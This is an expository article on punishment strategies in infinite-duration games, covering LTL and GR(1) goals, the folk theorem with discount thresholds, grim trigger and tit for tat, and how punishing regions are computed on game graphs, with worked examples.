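# Punishment strategies in infinite-duration games: how deviators are deterred and how punishing regions are computed

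## Infinite games and goals written in temporal logic

In an infinite-duration game, the players act, the situation changes, and they act again, with no last move. A punishment strategy is a plan for deterring players from leaving an agreed course of play. If one player deviates, the others act from then on to make that player do badly. If the threat is severe enough, nobody gains by deviating, and the others never have to carry it out. Economists use the idea to explain how competitors who meet repeatedly can keep to an agreement that no court enforces. Computer scientists came to it through systems that run with no planned end, such as servers, communication protocols and railway controllers. When several such components pursue goals of their own, an engineer wants to know which behaviours of the whole system are stable.

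### From repeated games to games on graphs

The economists' model is the simpler one. A repeated game consists of a single game, the stage game, which the same players play over and over. Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023), in *Games on Graphs*, a textbook, use the example of a wireless channel that two users share. In each time slot, each user either emits a message or waits. A message gets through only if the other user is silent, and every attempt costs something. The payoffs for one slot, with user 1's first, are:

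| | User 2 emits | User 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **User 1 emits** | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| **User 1 waits** | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

When the slots go on forever, the users can take turns, and each then earns 2 in every other slot. An infinite sum of payoffs usually has no finite value, so the theory uses the long-run average (here 1 for each user) or a sum that gives later payoffs less weight. If user 2 instead emits in every slot, user 1 can do no better than wait and earn 0. This is user 1's minmax value, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible.

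A repeated game offers the same choices in every round. Most systems do not: a train that has already entered a crossing cannot ask to enter it. To model this one needs a game with states. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), call their version a concurrent game structure. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, use the word arena for nearly the same object, which has these parts:

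- a finite set of players;
- a finite set of actions, where a joint action consists of one action for each player;
- a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state;
- a transition function tr, which fixes the next state for every state and every joint action;
- a labelling of the states, which lists the atomic propositions (simple facts such as "request") that are true in each.

"Concurrent" means that the players choose at the same moment, without seeing one another's choices. The transition function can be large because, for example, ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions in every state.

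A repeated game has a single state, and every joint action leads back to it. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) likewise defines repeated games as stochastic games (games in which chance helps determine the next state) with a single stage game. With one state the labels never change, so the payoffs have to depend on the joint actions. To track the course of play through the states instead, we can let the state record the outcome of the last round. The wireless channel then has three states: *one* if only user 1 emitted in the last slot, *two* if only user 2 did, and *none* if both emitted or both waited. State *one* carries the label sent₁ and state *two* the label sent₂.

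In a turn-based game, only one player has a real choice in each state, and that player's action decides the next state. Alur and colleagues' example is a train and a gate controller at a railroad crossing. When the train is away from the gate, it can stay away or request entry. The controller can then grant the request, deny it (which sends the train back to where it was) or delay. A train with a grant can enter the gate or give up its permission. Once the train is in the gate, the controller either keeps the gate closed to new requests, which leaves the state unchanged, or reopens it, which returns the game to its first state. The train chooses in two of the game's four states and the controller in the other two.

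### Strategies and plays

A strategy fixes what a player does in every situation that can arise. Gutierrez and colleagues model it as a finite-state machine with an action assigned to each internal state. In every round, the machine outputs the action of its current internal state, reads the joint action that all the players have just taken, and moves to its next internal state by a fixed rule.

Suppose the two users of the channel agree to take turns, with user 1 going first. User 1 can follow a machine with three states, "my turn", "your turn" and "alarm". The machine emits in "my turn", waits in "your turn", and switches between the two as long as user 2 respects the order. If user 2 emits during "my turn", the machine goes to "alarm" and emits forever, so user 2 never gets a message through again.

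The machine needs to read actions as well as states. If a third user shares the channel and user 2's slot ends in the state *none*, then either user 2 stayed silent or another user emitted at the same time. User 1, who waited, cannot tell from the state which of them broke the agreement. Bertrand and colleagues include actions in the history of a game because the states before and after a move may not reveal who took which action. Alur and colleagues let strategies depend only on the sequence of states, which gives the players less information.

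Once every player has a strategy, given as a finite-state machine, the initial state determines exactly one play, the infinite sequence of states and joint actions (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), and so on. The game and the machines have finitely many states, so some combination of these states must recur. The play is therefore a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever.

### Goals in linear temporal logic

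The players still need something to want. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a language for properties of infinite sequences. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for stating what programs that run indefinitely should do. An LTL formula is true or false of a whole play, judged by the labels of the states along it. To the usual "and", "or" and "not" the logic adds operators about time:

- X p ("next"): p holds at the next step.
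- p U q ("until"): q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later step.
- G p ("always"): p holds now and at every later step.

The last two are abbreviations. F p is short for "true U p", and G p is short for "not F not p". The operators can also be nested. GF p means that at every step p holds either then or later, so p holds infinitely often. FG p means that from some point on p always holds. When the two users take turns on the channel, GF sent₁ is true and FG sent₁ is false.

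Much of what follows concerns a fragment of LTL with the name Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). Its formulas have the form

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ),

where ∧ is "and", → is "if … then", and each pᵢ and qᵢ is a combination of labels without any temporal operators. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, read the left side as assumptions about the environment and the right side as guarantees that the system gives in return. If each assumption holds infinitely often, so must each guarantee. An everyday instance is GF request → GF grant: if requests keep coming, grants keep coming.

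The example is weaker than it may sound. A controller that grants every hundredth request satisfies it, and so does one that ignores a single request after which no other arrives, because then the "if" part is false. The stricter requirement that a grant eventually follows every request is G(request → F grant). This formula is not in GR(1) form, but an engineer can put it in that form by adding a label "pending", which is true from a request until the next grant, and writing GF ¬pending (¬ means "not").

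Whether a play satisfies a GR(1) goal depends only on what happens infinitely often, so changing any finite beginning of the play makes no difference. Bertrand and colleagues call such goals prefix-independent. To check a play that ends in a loop, it is enough to collect the labels that occur in the loop. F p is not prefix-independent, since a single early p satisfies it.

*Spectra* (2019), a paper on a specification language for reactive systems, reports that GR(1) can express most of the well-known LTL specification patterns. The most relevant limitation here is that GR(1) cannot include an FG condition in a list of guarantees, although it can express FG p on its own as the equivalent formula GF ¬p → GF false. *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) gives the example of a robot that must eventually stay in some stable zone forever. If the robot must also deliver parcels infinitely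 often, the conjunction falls outside GR(1), and the fast methods for GR(1) no longer apply directly.

### Payoffs and Nash equilibrium

Each player i now has a formula γᵢ as a goal and receives a payoff of 1 if γᵢ holds on the play and 0 if it does not. The payoff does not depend on how soon or how often the goal is met, or on how narrowly it fails.

A deviation is one player's switch to another strategy while all the others keep theirs. A combination of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no deviation pays. Writing σ for the combination, π(σ) for the play it produces and (σ₋ᵢ, σᵢ′) for the combination after player i has switched to σᵢ′, the condition is

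payᵢ(π(σ)) ≥ payᵢ(π(σ₋ᵢ, σᵢ′)) for every player i and every strategy σᵢ′.

With payoffs of 0 and 1, a winner cannot gain by deviating, so checking for an equilibrium only requires looking at the losers. Give the users of the two-user channel the goals GF sent₁ and GF sent₂. Taking turns is an equilibrium in which both win. It is also an equilibrium if user 1 always emits and user 2 always waits, since user 2 loses but would only cause collisions by emitting. If both always emit, both lose, but this is still an equilibrium because a user who stops emitting still gets nothing through. If both always wait, it is not an equilibrium, because either user could start to emit and win. In an equilibrium, the others' strategies must defeat every alternative available to a loser. This is why a player's punishing states, those from which all the others together can make the player's goal fail, will be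 important.

John Nash defined the equilibrium in 1950 and showed that one always exists (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023, *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*). His result covers one-shot games with finitely many players and actions, in which players can randomise. The machines described above do not randomise, and without randomisation some games have no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors with fixed choices, for example, at least one player would always rather have chosen differently.

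### Two opponents on a graph

To decide whether the other players can defeat player j, we can treat them as a single opponent. This gives a two-player zero-sum game in which one side wants a formula to hold on the play and the other wants it to fail. A side's strategy is winning from a state if that side achieves its goal in every play that starts there and follows the strategy. A side's winning region is the set of states from which it has a winning strategy.

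The crossing shows how this works. Let the train's goal be F in_gate, to be in the gate at least once, and let the controller oppose it. The train wins from the state where it holds a grant, because it can simply enter, and from the state where it is already in the gate. From the other two states the controller wins by denying every request. Now change the goal to GF in_gate, to be in the gate infinitely often. The train's winning region becomes empty. Even a train that is in the gate loses, provided the controller reopens the gate, lets the train go back to the start and then denies all its requests. (A controller that kept the gate closed forever would lose, since the train would then be in the gate for good.)

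No state can belong to both regions. If both sides had a winning strategy from the same state, playing these strategies against each other would produce a play that both satisfies and violates the formula. A game is called determined if every state belongs to one of the regions, meaning that one side can force a win from there. Turn-based games with perfect information are determined for all Borel conditions, a very broad class of goals that includes everything LTL can express.

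This fails when players move simultaneously. Bertrand and colleagues again give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy loses to some strategy of the opponent, so neither player can force a win. In a concurrent game, then, even if player j cannot force the goal, the others may have no fixed plan that prevents it.

### How hard a question is to decide

Computer scientists classify the problem of deciding whether a side wins from a given state by how the time or memory needed to solve it grows with the size n of the input, here the graph and the formulas. A problem is in polynomial time if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even though finding the evidence may take much longer. It is in PSPACE if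 some algorithm solves it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. It is in 2EXPTIME if some algorithm solves it in a doubly exponential number of steps, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 10 that number has 309 digits, while n² is 100.

Each of these classes contains the ones before it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. Completeness for NP or PSPACE counts as strong evidence that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, and completeness for 2EXPTIME proves it.

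Checking that every play of a finite system satisfies an LTL formula takes polynomial space, but finding the winner of a two-player game with an LTL goal is 2EXPTIME-complete. The classical method turns the formula into an automaton and then makes the automaton deterministic, and each step can increase the size exponentially. For a GR(1) goal with m assumptions and n guarantees, on a graph with N states, Bloem and colleagues solve the two-player game in O(m·n·N²) steps, where each step computes all the predecessors of a set of states. This bound is polynomial in the size of the graph, but a system with thirty true-or-false variables has about a billion states.

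## The folk theorem: how the threat of punishment sustains cooperation

In a repeated game, players face the same situation every round, so they can punish a deviator without searching a graph for a plan. They can pick the joint action that hurts the deviator most and repeat it forever. The folk theorem, which economists worked out for this setting, describes how much the threat of punishment can achieve, and much of the reasoning behind it carries over to games with states.

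The two users of the wireless channel need no threat to take turns. A user who emits out of turn causes a collision and earns −1 instead of 0, so neither wants to break the agreement anyway. The prisoner's dilemma is harder. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

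Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. The only Nash equilibrium of a single round is therefore for both to defect, although both would be better off if they both cooperated.

### Feasible payoffs and the minmax value

A list of payoffs, one for each player, is feasible if it is a weighted average, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, of the payoffs that the joint actions yield in one round. Players reach such an average by dividing the rounds among several joint actions. For example, if both players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate for three rounds, player 1 alone defects in the fourth, and they repeat this cycle forever, player 1 averages 1.25 per round and player 2 averages 0.5. On a graph with player 1's payoff on one axis and player 2's on the other, the feasible payoffs of this game fill the quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (2, −1),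 (1, 1) and (−1, 2).

Not all of these can be stable, because no player will put up with less than the minmax value, the lowest payoff that the others can force. For player i it is

vᵢ = min over α₋ᵢ of ( max over aᵢ of gᵢ(aᵢ, α₋ᵢ) ).

Here gᵢ is player i's payoff in one round, aᵢ is an action of player i, and α₋ᵢ is a choice of action by each of the others, who may randomise.

Randomising can make the punishment harsher. Ozdaglar (2010), in *Lecture 15*, of an MIT course on game theory, gives an example in which player 1 has three actions and these payoffs:

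| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | −2 | 1 |
| **M** | 1 | −2 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 |

If player 2 always plays L, player 1 can earn 1 by playing M, and if player 2 always plays R, player 1 can earn 1 by playing U. But if player 2 chooses between L and R with a fair coin, U and M each lose player 1 half a point on average, so player 1's best reply is D, which earns 0. The minmax value is therefore 0, and player 2 can hold player 1 to it by playing L with any probability between one third and two thirds. With three or more players, the minmax value becomes hard to compute because the punishers have to randomise independently of one another.

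A list of payoffs is individually rational if each player gets at least their minmax value. In the prisoner's dilemma this value is 0 for both players, since a player whose opponent defects can get 0 by defecting too. The feasible and individually rational payoffs fill the area with corners (0, 0), (1.5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1.5).

### The theorem for long-run averages

Suppose each player cares about their long-run average payoff and sees all past actions. The Nash folk theorem then states that the equilibrium payoffs of the infinitely repeated game are exactly the feasible and individually rational payoffs of the stage game. The proof below follows Sorin's *Repeated Games with Complete Information* (1992).

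One direction of the theorem has a short proof. Equilibrium payoffs are feasible because they are averages of one-round payoffs. They are also individually rational. Given the others' strategies, player i can work out after every history which joint action, possibly random, the others will play next, and choose a best reply. By the definition of the minmax value, this reply gives player i an expected payoff of at least vᵢ in every round. If a combination of strategies gave player i less than vᵢ, player i would gain by switching to these replies, so the combination would not be an equilibrium.

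For the other direction, take any payoffs u that are feasible and individually rational, and build an equilibrium that yields them:

1. **Agree on a path.** The players fix an infinite sequence of joint actions whose averages are u, such as the four-round cycle above. If the weights are not fractions, longer and longer cycles can come as close to u as the players like.
2. **Detect the first deviation.** The path prescribes one definite action for each player in each round, so one wrong action shows who deviated. If the path called for a coin toss, a deviator could pass off a chosen action as luck.
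3. **Hold the deviator to the minmax value forever.** From the next round on, all the others play the minmax punishment against the deviator, whatever the deviator does.

A player j who follows the path earns uⱼ on average. If j deviates, j earns at most vⱼ on average in the rounds after that, and vⱼ is no greater than uⱼ, so j gains nothing by deviating. The strategies also need a rule for when two players leave the path in the same round, but any rule will do, because a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one player at a time.

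The proof leaves out what the deviator earns in the round of the deviation because a single round's payoff does not affect the long-run average. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects once against a partner who then defects forever earns 2 in that round and at most 0 in each later one. After a thousand rounds the average is at most 0.002, and this bound keeps falling towards 0. Even a payoff of a million in the first round would average out to 0. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) remark in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that a deviator can benefit under the long-run average criterion only by gaining in infinitely many rounds.

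Rubinstein (1979), in *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion*, regards this indifference to any finite stretch of play as a drawback, and instead ranks one sequence of payoffs above another if its running total eventually stays ahead by some fixed margin. A single gain then matters, so an agreement to repeat one joint action is stable only if every player who could gain by deviating earns strictly more than their minmax value.

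For a prefix-independent goal such as GF p, what happens before punishment begins does not affect whether the goal is met. If player j wants GF p and deviates, the outcome depends only on whether the other players can make the goal fail from then on. This reasoning does not hold for F p, because player j achieves the goal as soon as a deviation makes p true, and later punishment cannot undo that.

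### Patience: the discounted version

Most economic models give later payoffs less weight. A discount factor δ, at least 0 and less than 1, multiplies a payoff once for every round of delay, so that the payoffs g₀, g₁, g₂, … are worth

(1 − δ)(g₀ + δg₁ + δ²g₂ + …).

The factor (1 − δ) puts the discounted sum on the scale of a single round, so a player who earns 1 in every round has a total payoff of 1. Under discounting, a one-off gain affects this total, so the threatened punishment must outweigh the gain.

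Let u be what a player earns per round under the agreement, M the most that the player can earn in the round of a deviation, and v the payoff per round under punishment. A player who keeps to the agreement gets u. A player who deviates now gets M once and v in every round after that, which is worth (1 − δ)M + δv. Deviating does not pay if

u ≥ (1 − δ)M + δv.

Collecting the terms with δ gives δ(M − v) ≥ M − u, and therefore

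δ ≥ (M − u)/(M − v).

The numerator is the one-round gain from deviating, and the denominator is the difference between the deviation payoff and the punishment payoff. Waiting before deviating does not change the condition, because the payoffs before the deviation are the same either way. If the players' thresholds differ, the discount factor must meet the highest one.

In the prisoner's dilemma, M = 2, u = 1 and v = 0, so the threshold is (2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = 1/2. Two players who value the next round at least half as much as the present one can keep cooperating under the threat of permanent defection.

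Aumann's (2005) Nobel lecture, *War and Peace*, uses a game with a stronger temptation. Rowena chooses between a division that gives her and Colin 10 each and one that gives her 100 and Colin 1. Colin simultaneously chooses whether to accept her division or punish her, which leaves both with nothing. If Colin threatens to punish forever after one greedy division, Rowena's threshold is (100 − 10)/(100 − 0) = 0.9.

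Cooperation can be harder to sustain with more players. Suppose n firms make the same product at the same unit cost and agree to charge the monopoly price, so that each earns 1/n of the total profit. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes almost the whole profit for one period, after which all the firms sell at cost and earn nothing. To deter undercutting, the discount factor must be at least 1 − 1/n, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) also derives. This minimum is 1/2 for two firms and 0.9 for ten.

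If the payoffs vary along the path, the condition has to hold at the worst point of the path. Suppose the players of the prisoner's dilemma take turns defecting alone, so that each earns 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on. A player is tempted to deviate in the rounds that pay −1. Accepting the −1 and continuing to alternate is worth (2δ − 1)/(1 + δ), while defecting earns 0 in that round and every later one. The agreement holds if 2δ − 1 ≥ 0, so the threshold is again 1/2.

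The discounted theorem is slightly weaker than the one for averages. As Ozdaglar states it, for any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than the minmax value, there is a threshold such that some Nash equilibrium yields those payoffs whenever the discount factor is above it. If the players have to cycle through several joint actions and have no public coin to coordinate their choices, they may only get close to these payoffs. The payoffs must be strictly above the minmax value because if u equals v and M is higher, the threshold is 1, and an impatient player's discount factor is below 1.

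Sorin describes a game, due to Forges, Mertens and Neyman, in which discounting changes the equilibrium payoffs. Players 1 and 2 each choose one of two options. Player 1 gets a point if the choices match, and player 2 gets one if they differ. Player 3 makes no choice and gets a point only if both others choose the second option. By alternating between a match on the second option and a mismatch, the players can average 1/2 each, and under long-run averages this is an equilibrium. With discounting it is not, however patient the players are. Players 1 and 2 would be getting only their minmax value of 1/2, so no punishment could hold them below it, and in each round the one due to lose could win the point by switching options. In equilibrium both must randomise evenly in every round, so player 3 averages only 1/4.

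The discount factor δ can also be read as the probability that the game continues after each round, since expected payoffs then carry the same weights. Under this reading, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma requires at least an even chance of another round. If the players know which round is last, they defect in every round. In the last round no future punishment remains, so both defect. In the round before, the threat to defect next time deters neither player, since both will defect anyway. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

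According to *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025), many game theorists prefer payoffs without discounting, but ignoring impatience altogether is unrealistic. That objection is fair when the players are firms or households, but it has less force for a server whose specification only requires it to answer infinitely often, because the designer has chosen to ignore delay.

### Grim trigger and punishments that end

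The strategy that threatens permanent defection has the name grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. A milder rule is for both players to defect for T rounds after a defection and then to cooperate again. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a deviator gains 1 at once and loses 1 in each of the T punishment rounds, so the rule deters if

δ + δ² + … + δᵀ ≥ 1.

One round of punishment is never enough when the discount factor δ is below 1. Two rounds are enough when δ is at least about 0.62, and three when it is at least about 0.54. As the number of rounds T grows, the threshold falls towards 1/2, the threshold for grim trigger. Grim trigger, the longest punishment, therefore deters players over the widest range of discount factors, but shorter punishments are enough to deter patient players.

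Tit for tat starts with cooperation and then copies the other player's previous action. It answers one defection with one round of defection, yet its threshold in this game is 1/2, the same as grim trigger's. Under the T-round rule, both players defect during the punishment and earn 0, but to restore cooperation with tit for tat, a deviator has to cooperate while the other player defects, and earns −1. Each act of cooperation lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. A defection against tit for tat therefore gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so it is not profitable if 2δ ≥ 1.

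The strategies differ more clearly in how they respond to mistakes than in their thresholds. Suppose one of two players defects once by accident. Two grim-trigger players then defect forever. Two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting forever, and each averages 1/2. Under the T-round rule, the players return to cooperation after T rounds. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that simple strategies such as tit for tat did well in the computer tournaments of the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Those results are evidence of how strategies fare against a mixed field of opponents, whereas the equilibrium condition assumes one known opponent and perfect execution.

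### From folklore to Friedman's theorem

The folk theorem got its name because game theorists knew it, or at least believed it, before anyone had published a proof. In the 1950s several of them conjectured that rational players could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that went on long enough, and R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed the idea in their 1957 book *Games and Decisions*. In 1959 Robert Aumann gave the first formal definition of the infinitely repeated game. His theorem concerned a more demanding kind of equilibrium, in which no group of players can deviate together to the benefit of all its members. When each group is a single player, it gives the folk theorem for long-run average payoffs.

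The economist James Friedman came to the subject from oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers who meet again in every period. In *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971), he proved a version of the theorem for players who discount future payoffs. ("Supergame" is an older word for an infinitely repeated game.) In his version, all players respond to any deviation by switching permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, instead of holding the deviator to the minmax value. If the agreement gives every player i more than the payoff eᵢ from that equilibrium, the agreement is stable once the players are patient enough. The threshold has the same form as before, (M − u)/(M − e).

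In the prisoner's dilemma the two theorems coincide, because mutual defection is both the stage-game equilibrium and the minmax punishment. They differ in Aumann's game, where the only equilibrium of a single round is that Rowena takes 100 and Colin accepts 1. Switching to it would reward Rowena for her greed, so Friedman's theorem cannot support the even division. Its advantage is that the players are willing to carry out the threat, since each is playing a best reply to the others, whereas under minmax punishment Colin gives up his 1 in every round in which he punishes. In his introduction, Friedman even argues that the usual notion of a threat makes no sense in these games, and he speaks of "temptation" instead.

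### What the theorem leaves open

The folk theorem describes a set of possible equilibria and does not predict which of them will occur. In the prisoner's dilemma with patient players, it is an equilibrium for both to play grim trigger, and they then cooperate forever. It is also an equilibrium for both to defect in every round, whatever happens. So is the lopsided agreement that gives player 1 an average of 1.25 and player 2 an average of 0.5, if the players are patient enough. According to the MIT lecture slides *Repeated Games* (2024), analysts usually describe the whole set, and sometimes assume that the players coordinate on a cooperative equilibrium when there is one.

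Repetition can even leave both players worse off. In another of Ozdaglar's examples, each player chooses A, B or C. A is the best action whatever the other player does, so in a single round both play A and earn 2 each. If both play B, each earns 1, and a player whose opponent plays C earns at most 0. In the repeated game, the threat of C can hold both players to B forever, just as the same kind of threat sustains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The threshold here is (2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = 1/2.

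Aumann calls repetition an enforcement mechanism. Sorin (2023), in *Aumann and Game Theory*, more carefully separates enabling cooperation from enforcing it, which requires further assumptions, such as limits on how much of the past the players remember. The folk theorem supports only the claim that repetition enables cooperation, since mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

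The theory is also hard to refute by watching people play, because so many equilibria exist. When payoffs are long-run averages, any finite record of moves in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is consistent with an equilibrium. The equilibrium strategies prescribe exactly those moves, then cooperation forever, with permanent punishment for any deviation.

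## What a punishing state is

In a game on a graph, unlike in a repeated game, how hard the other players can punish a deviator depends on the current state. At the railroad crossing, the controller can keep the train out of the gate by denying its requests, but not once the train holds a grant. The threat to keep the train out therefore works from only two of the four states.

### The definition

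Fix a player j with goal γⱼ and a state s. Let σ₋ⱼ stand for a joint strategy of all the other players, which means one strategy for each of them, and let π((σ₋ⱼ, σⱼ′), s) be the play that starts in s when they follow σ₋ⱼ and player j follows σⱼ′. Gutierrez and colleagues then define:

- The joint strategy σ₋ⱼ is punishing for j in s if π((σ₋ⱼ, σⱼ′), s) violates γⱼ for every strategy σⱼ′ of player j.
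- The state s is punishing for j if some joint strategy of the others is punishing for j in s.
- The punishing region Punⱼ is the set of all punishing states for j.

The other players act as a coalition against j. The definition does not depend on their own goals, on whether j has deviated, or on whether the play ever reaches s. A state can therefore be punishing for j even if carrying out the punishment would make the punishers fail to achieve their own goals.

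Player j's punishing region can be empty, such as when j's goal holds on every play. It can also contain every state. If the train's goal is GF in_gate, for example, all four states of the crossing are punishing for the train. A state can also be punishing for several players at once. On the wireless channel, with the goals GF sent₁ and GF sent₂, either user can block the other by always emitting, so all three states are punishing for both users.

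### The coalition moves first

The order of "some" and "every" in the definition matters. A state s belongs to Punⱼ if

there is a σ₋ⱼ such that for every σⱼ′, the play π((σ₋ⱼ, σⱼ′), s) violates γⱼ.

The coalition needs a single strategy σ₋ⱼ that defeats every strategy σⱼ′ of player j. It would be easier to find, for each σⱼ′, some σ₋ⱼ that defeats it, because the coalition could then fit its strategy to the one j had chosen. Nash equilibrium requires the stricter condition because the others' strategies are already fixed when j considers a deviation, and j may look for the best reply to them.

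This order also has a meaning for the single round. The others' strategies are deterministic machines, so a player who knows them can work out what each of the others will do next. That is as good as seeing their actions before choosing one's own. We can therefore replace the original game with a turn-based game for two, in which every round has two steps:

1. In state s, the coalition chooses one action for each of its members.
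2. Player j sees these actions and chooses a reply, and the transition function gives the next state.

*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) calls this the sequentialisation of the game with respect to j. For parity goals, which depend on numbers attached to the states, the paper proves that Punⱼ is exactly the set of original states from which the coalition wins the sequentialised game. The proof turns a punishing strategy into a winning strategy for the coalition and, conversely, splits a winning coalition strategy into separate strategies for its members, each of whom plays their own part of the joint action. The members don't need to communicate during play because the plan is deterministic and everyone can see the play as it unfolds.

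Alur and colleagues build the same order into their logic for games, in which a formula can state that a group of players is able to bring something about. To evaluate such a formula, they let the group choose its moves in each round before its opponents do. One of their examples shows that the order can matter. A process controls a variable x, and its environment controls a variable y and wants to keep y equal to x. If both set their variables at the same moment, the environment has no strategy that guarantees this. If the environment may choose y based on the new value of x, it succeeds by copying that value.

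### Matching pennies

The coalition's disadvantage is easiest to see in a game with three states. In state m, players K and J each pick a bit, 0 or 1, at the same time. If the bits are equal, the play moves to state *good*, and if they differ, it moves to state *dead*. In either case it stays there forever. J's goal is GF good.

The state *dead* is punishing for J because the goal fails there whatever anyone does, and *good* is not punishing. For m to be punishing, K needs a strategy that defeats every strategy of J. Any strategy of K fixes a bit for state m, and J wins by picking the same bit, so m is not punishing.

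J cannot force a win from m, because J's strategy also fixes a bit and K can pick the other one. State m therefore lies outside both Pun_J and the set of states from which J can guarantee the goal. Only the state *good* belongs to the latter set.

If j can force the goal from s, then s is not punishing, because the strategy that forces the goal also defeats every strategy of the coalition. The converse can fail when players move at the same time. Alur and colleagues use the verbs "enforce" and "avoid" to make this distinction, and illustrate it with a game in which two players have two moves each and two of the four outcomes satisfy p. In this game, which is equivalent to matching pennies, player 1 cannot enforce p in the next state, and player 2 cannot avoid it. The converse holds in turn-based games because they are determined, so j can force the goal from every state outside Punⱼ.

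In a turn-based version of matching pennies, the player who moves second wins. So J wins from m if K has to show the bit first, and K would win if J had to go first.

When players may randomise, the probability of winning that a player can guarantee may lie strictly between 0 and 1. *Dicey Games* (2026) uses matching pennies as its opening example of a concurrent game and notes that the best strategy for the player who wants the two choices to agree wins with probability 1/2. The opponent can also hold that player to 1/2, so the order of moves no longer matters. *With a little help from your friends* (2023) gives matching pennies as the classical example of a concurrent game in which randomised strategies help, which they never do in turn-based games.

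The definition of Punⱼ allows only deterministic strategies. This restriction matters little for state m as it stands, because even if K could toss a coin, a J who expects to lose for certain would enter m for an even chance of winning. Now suppose that equal bits lead back to m instead of to *good*, and that J's goal is GF m, so that J has to match K's bit in every round forever. J can still do this against any deterministic strategy of K, so m is still not punishing under the definition. But if K tosses a fair coin in each round, J survives n rounds with probability 1/2ⁿ and therefore loses with probability 1.

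### An example with six states

The next game is turn-based and has two players, K and J. It will serve as the running example from here on.

| State | Who moves | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| c | K | p, q, e |
| d | K | c, r |
| p | J | c, d |
| q | J | c |
| e | J | c, r |
| r | J | e, r |

The play starts in c. The states p, q and r each carry a label of the same name, and the other three carry none. The goals are

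- for J: (GF p ∧ GF q) → GF r,
- for K: GF p.

J loses only if the play visits both p and q infinitely often and r only finitely often. For example, J wins if the play visits q three times and never again, no matter how often it visits p. K wins exactly when the play visits p infinitely often.

To punish J, K has to make the play visit p and q infinitely often and avoid r. K can do this by moving alternately to p and q from c, and always returning to c from d. After a visit to q, J can only return to c. After a visit to p, J can go to c directly or through d, so the play is back in c after at most two steps. The play therefore passes through c infinitely often and visits both p and q infinitely often. It never enters e or r, because only K could take it there. J's goal therefore fails, so c is punishing for J. The same plan brings the play from p, q or d to c within two steps, so these states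 are punishing for J too.

From e and r, K can do nothing. J goes to r, if the play is not already there, and stays in r forever. Every such play satisfies GF r, and with it J's goal. Therefore

Pun_J = {c, p, q, d}.

K has to vary the move at c. If K always went to p, the play would never visit q again, the "if" part of J's goal would be false, and J would win. Always going to q fails for the same reason. K has to remember which of the two was visited last, or at least make sure that both keep being visited. K also has to avoid ever moving from c to e or from d to r, because either move lets J settle in r for good.

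Now let J be the punisher. From e or r, J can again settle in r, and the play never visits p after that, so K's goal GF p fails. From the other four states, K can secure the goal by always going to p from c and always going to c from d. Then p comes back after every two or three steps, depending on whether J takes the detour through d. From q, J has to return to c anyway. Therefore

Pun_K = {e, r}.

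Only one player moves at a time in this game, so it has no state like m in matching pennies. J can force the goal from every state outside Pun_J, and K can do so from every state outside Pun_K.

### When the state alone is enough

The definition considers plays that start in s and ignores how the players got there. For GR(1) goals, this history doesn't matter because the goals are prefix-independent. A goal γ is prefix-independent if, for every finite history h and every play π that can follow it, the play hπ satisfies γ exactly when π does.

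Suppose a play reaches a state s in Punⱼ after some history h. The coalition can then follow its punishing strategy as if the game had just begun in s. The rest of the play violates γⱼ, so the whole play does too. The coalition can therefore use the same plan for s after any history. The history cannot help the coalition in a state outside Punⱼ either, since a plan that defeated j there after some history would also defeat j in a fresh play from that state. Similarly, *The Complexity of Admissibility in Omega-Regular Games* (2013) proves that when players with prefix-independent goals rule out dominated strategies step by step, the value of a history depends only on its last state.

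The goal F p is different. Change K's goal in the six-state example from GF p to F p. If we apply the definition as before, the punishing region is again {e, r}. From these two states J can settle in r, and a play that starts there never visits p, while from the other four states K can reach p. Now compare two ways of arriving in e:

- The play runs c, e. J can go to r and stay there, and K never sees p.
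- The play runs c, p, c, e. J can still go to r and stay there, but K has already achieved F p.

J can punish K after the short history but not after the longer one, even though both end in the same state. If K's goal were GF p, J could punish K after both. Because the history can matter when each player wants to reach a target, *On Relevant Equilibria in Reachability Games* (2019) checks for profitable deviations only among players who have not yet visited their targets.

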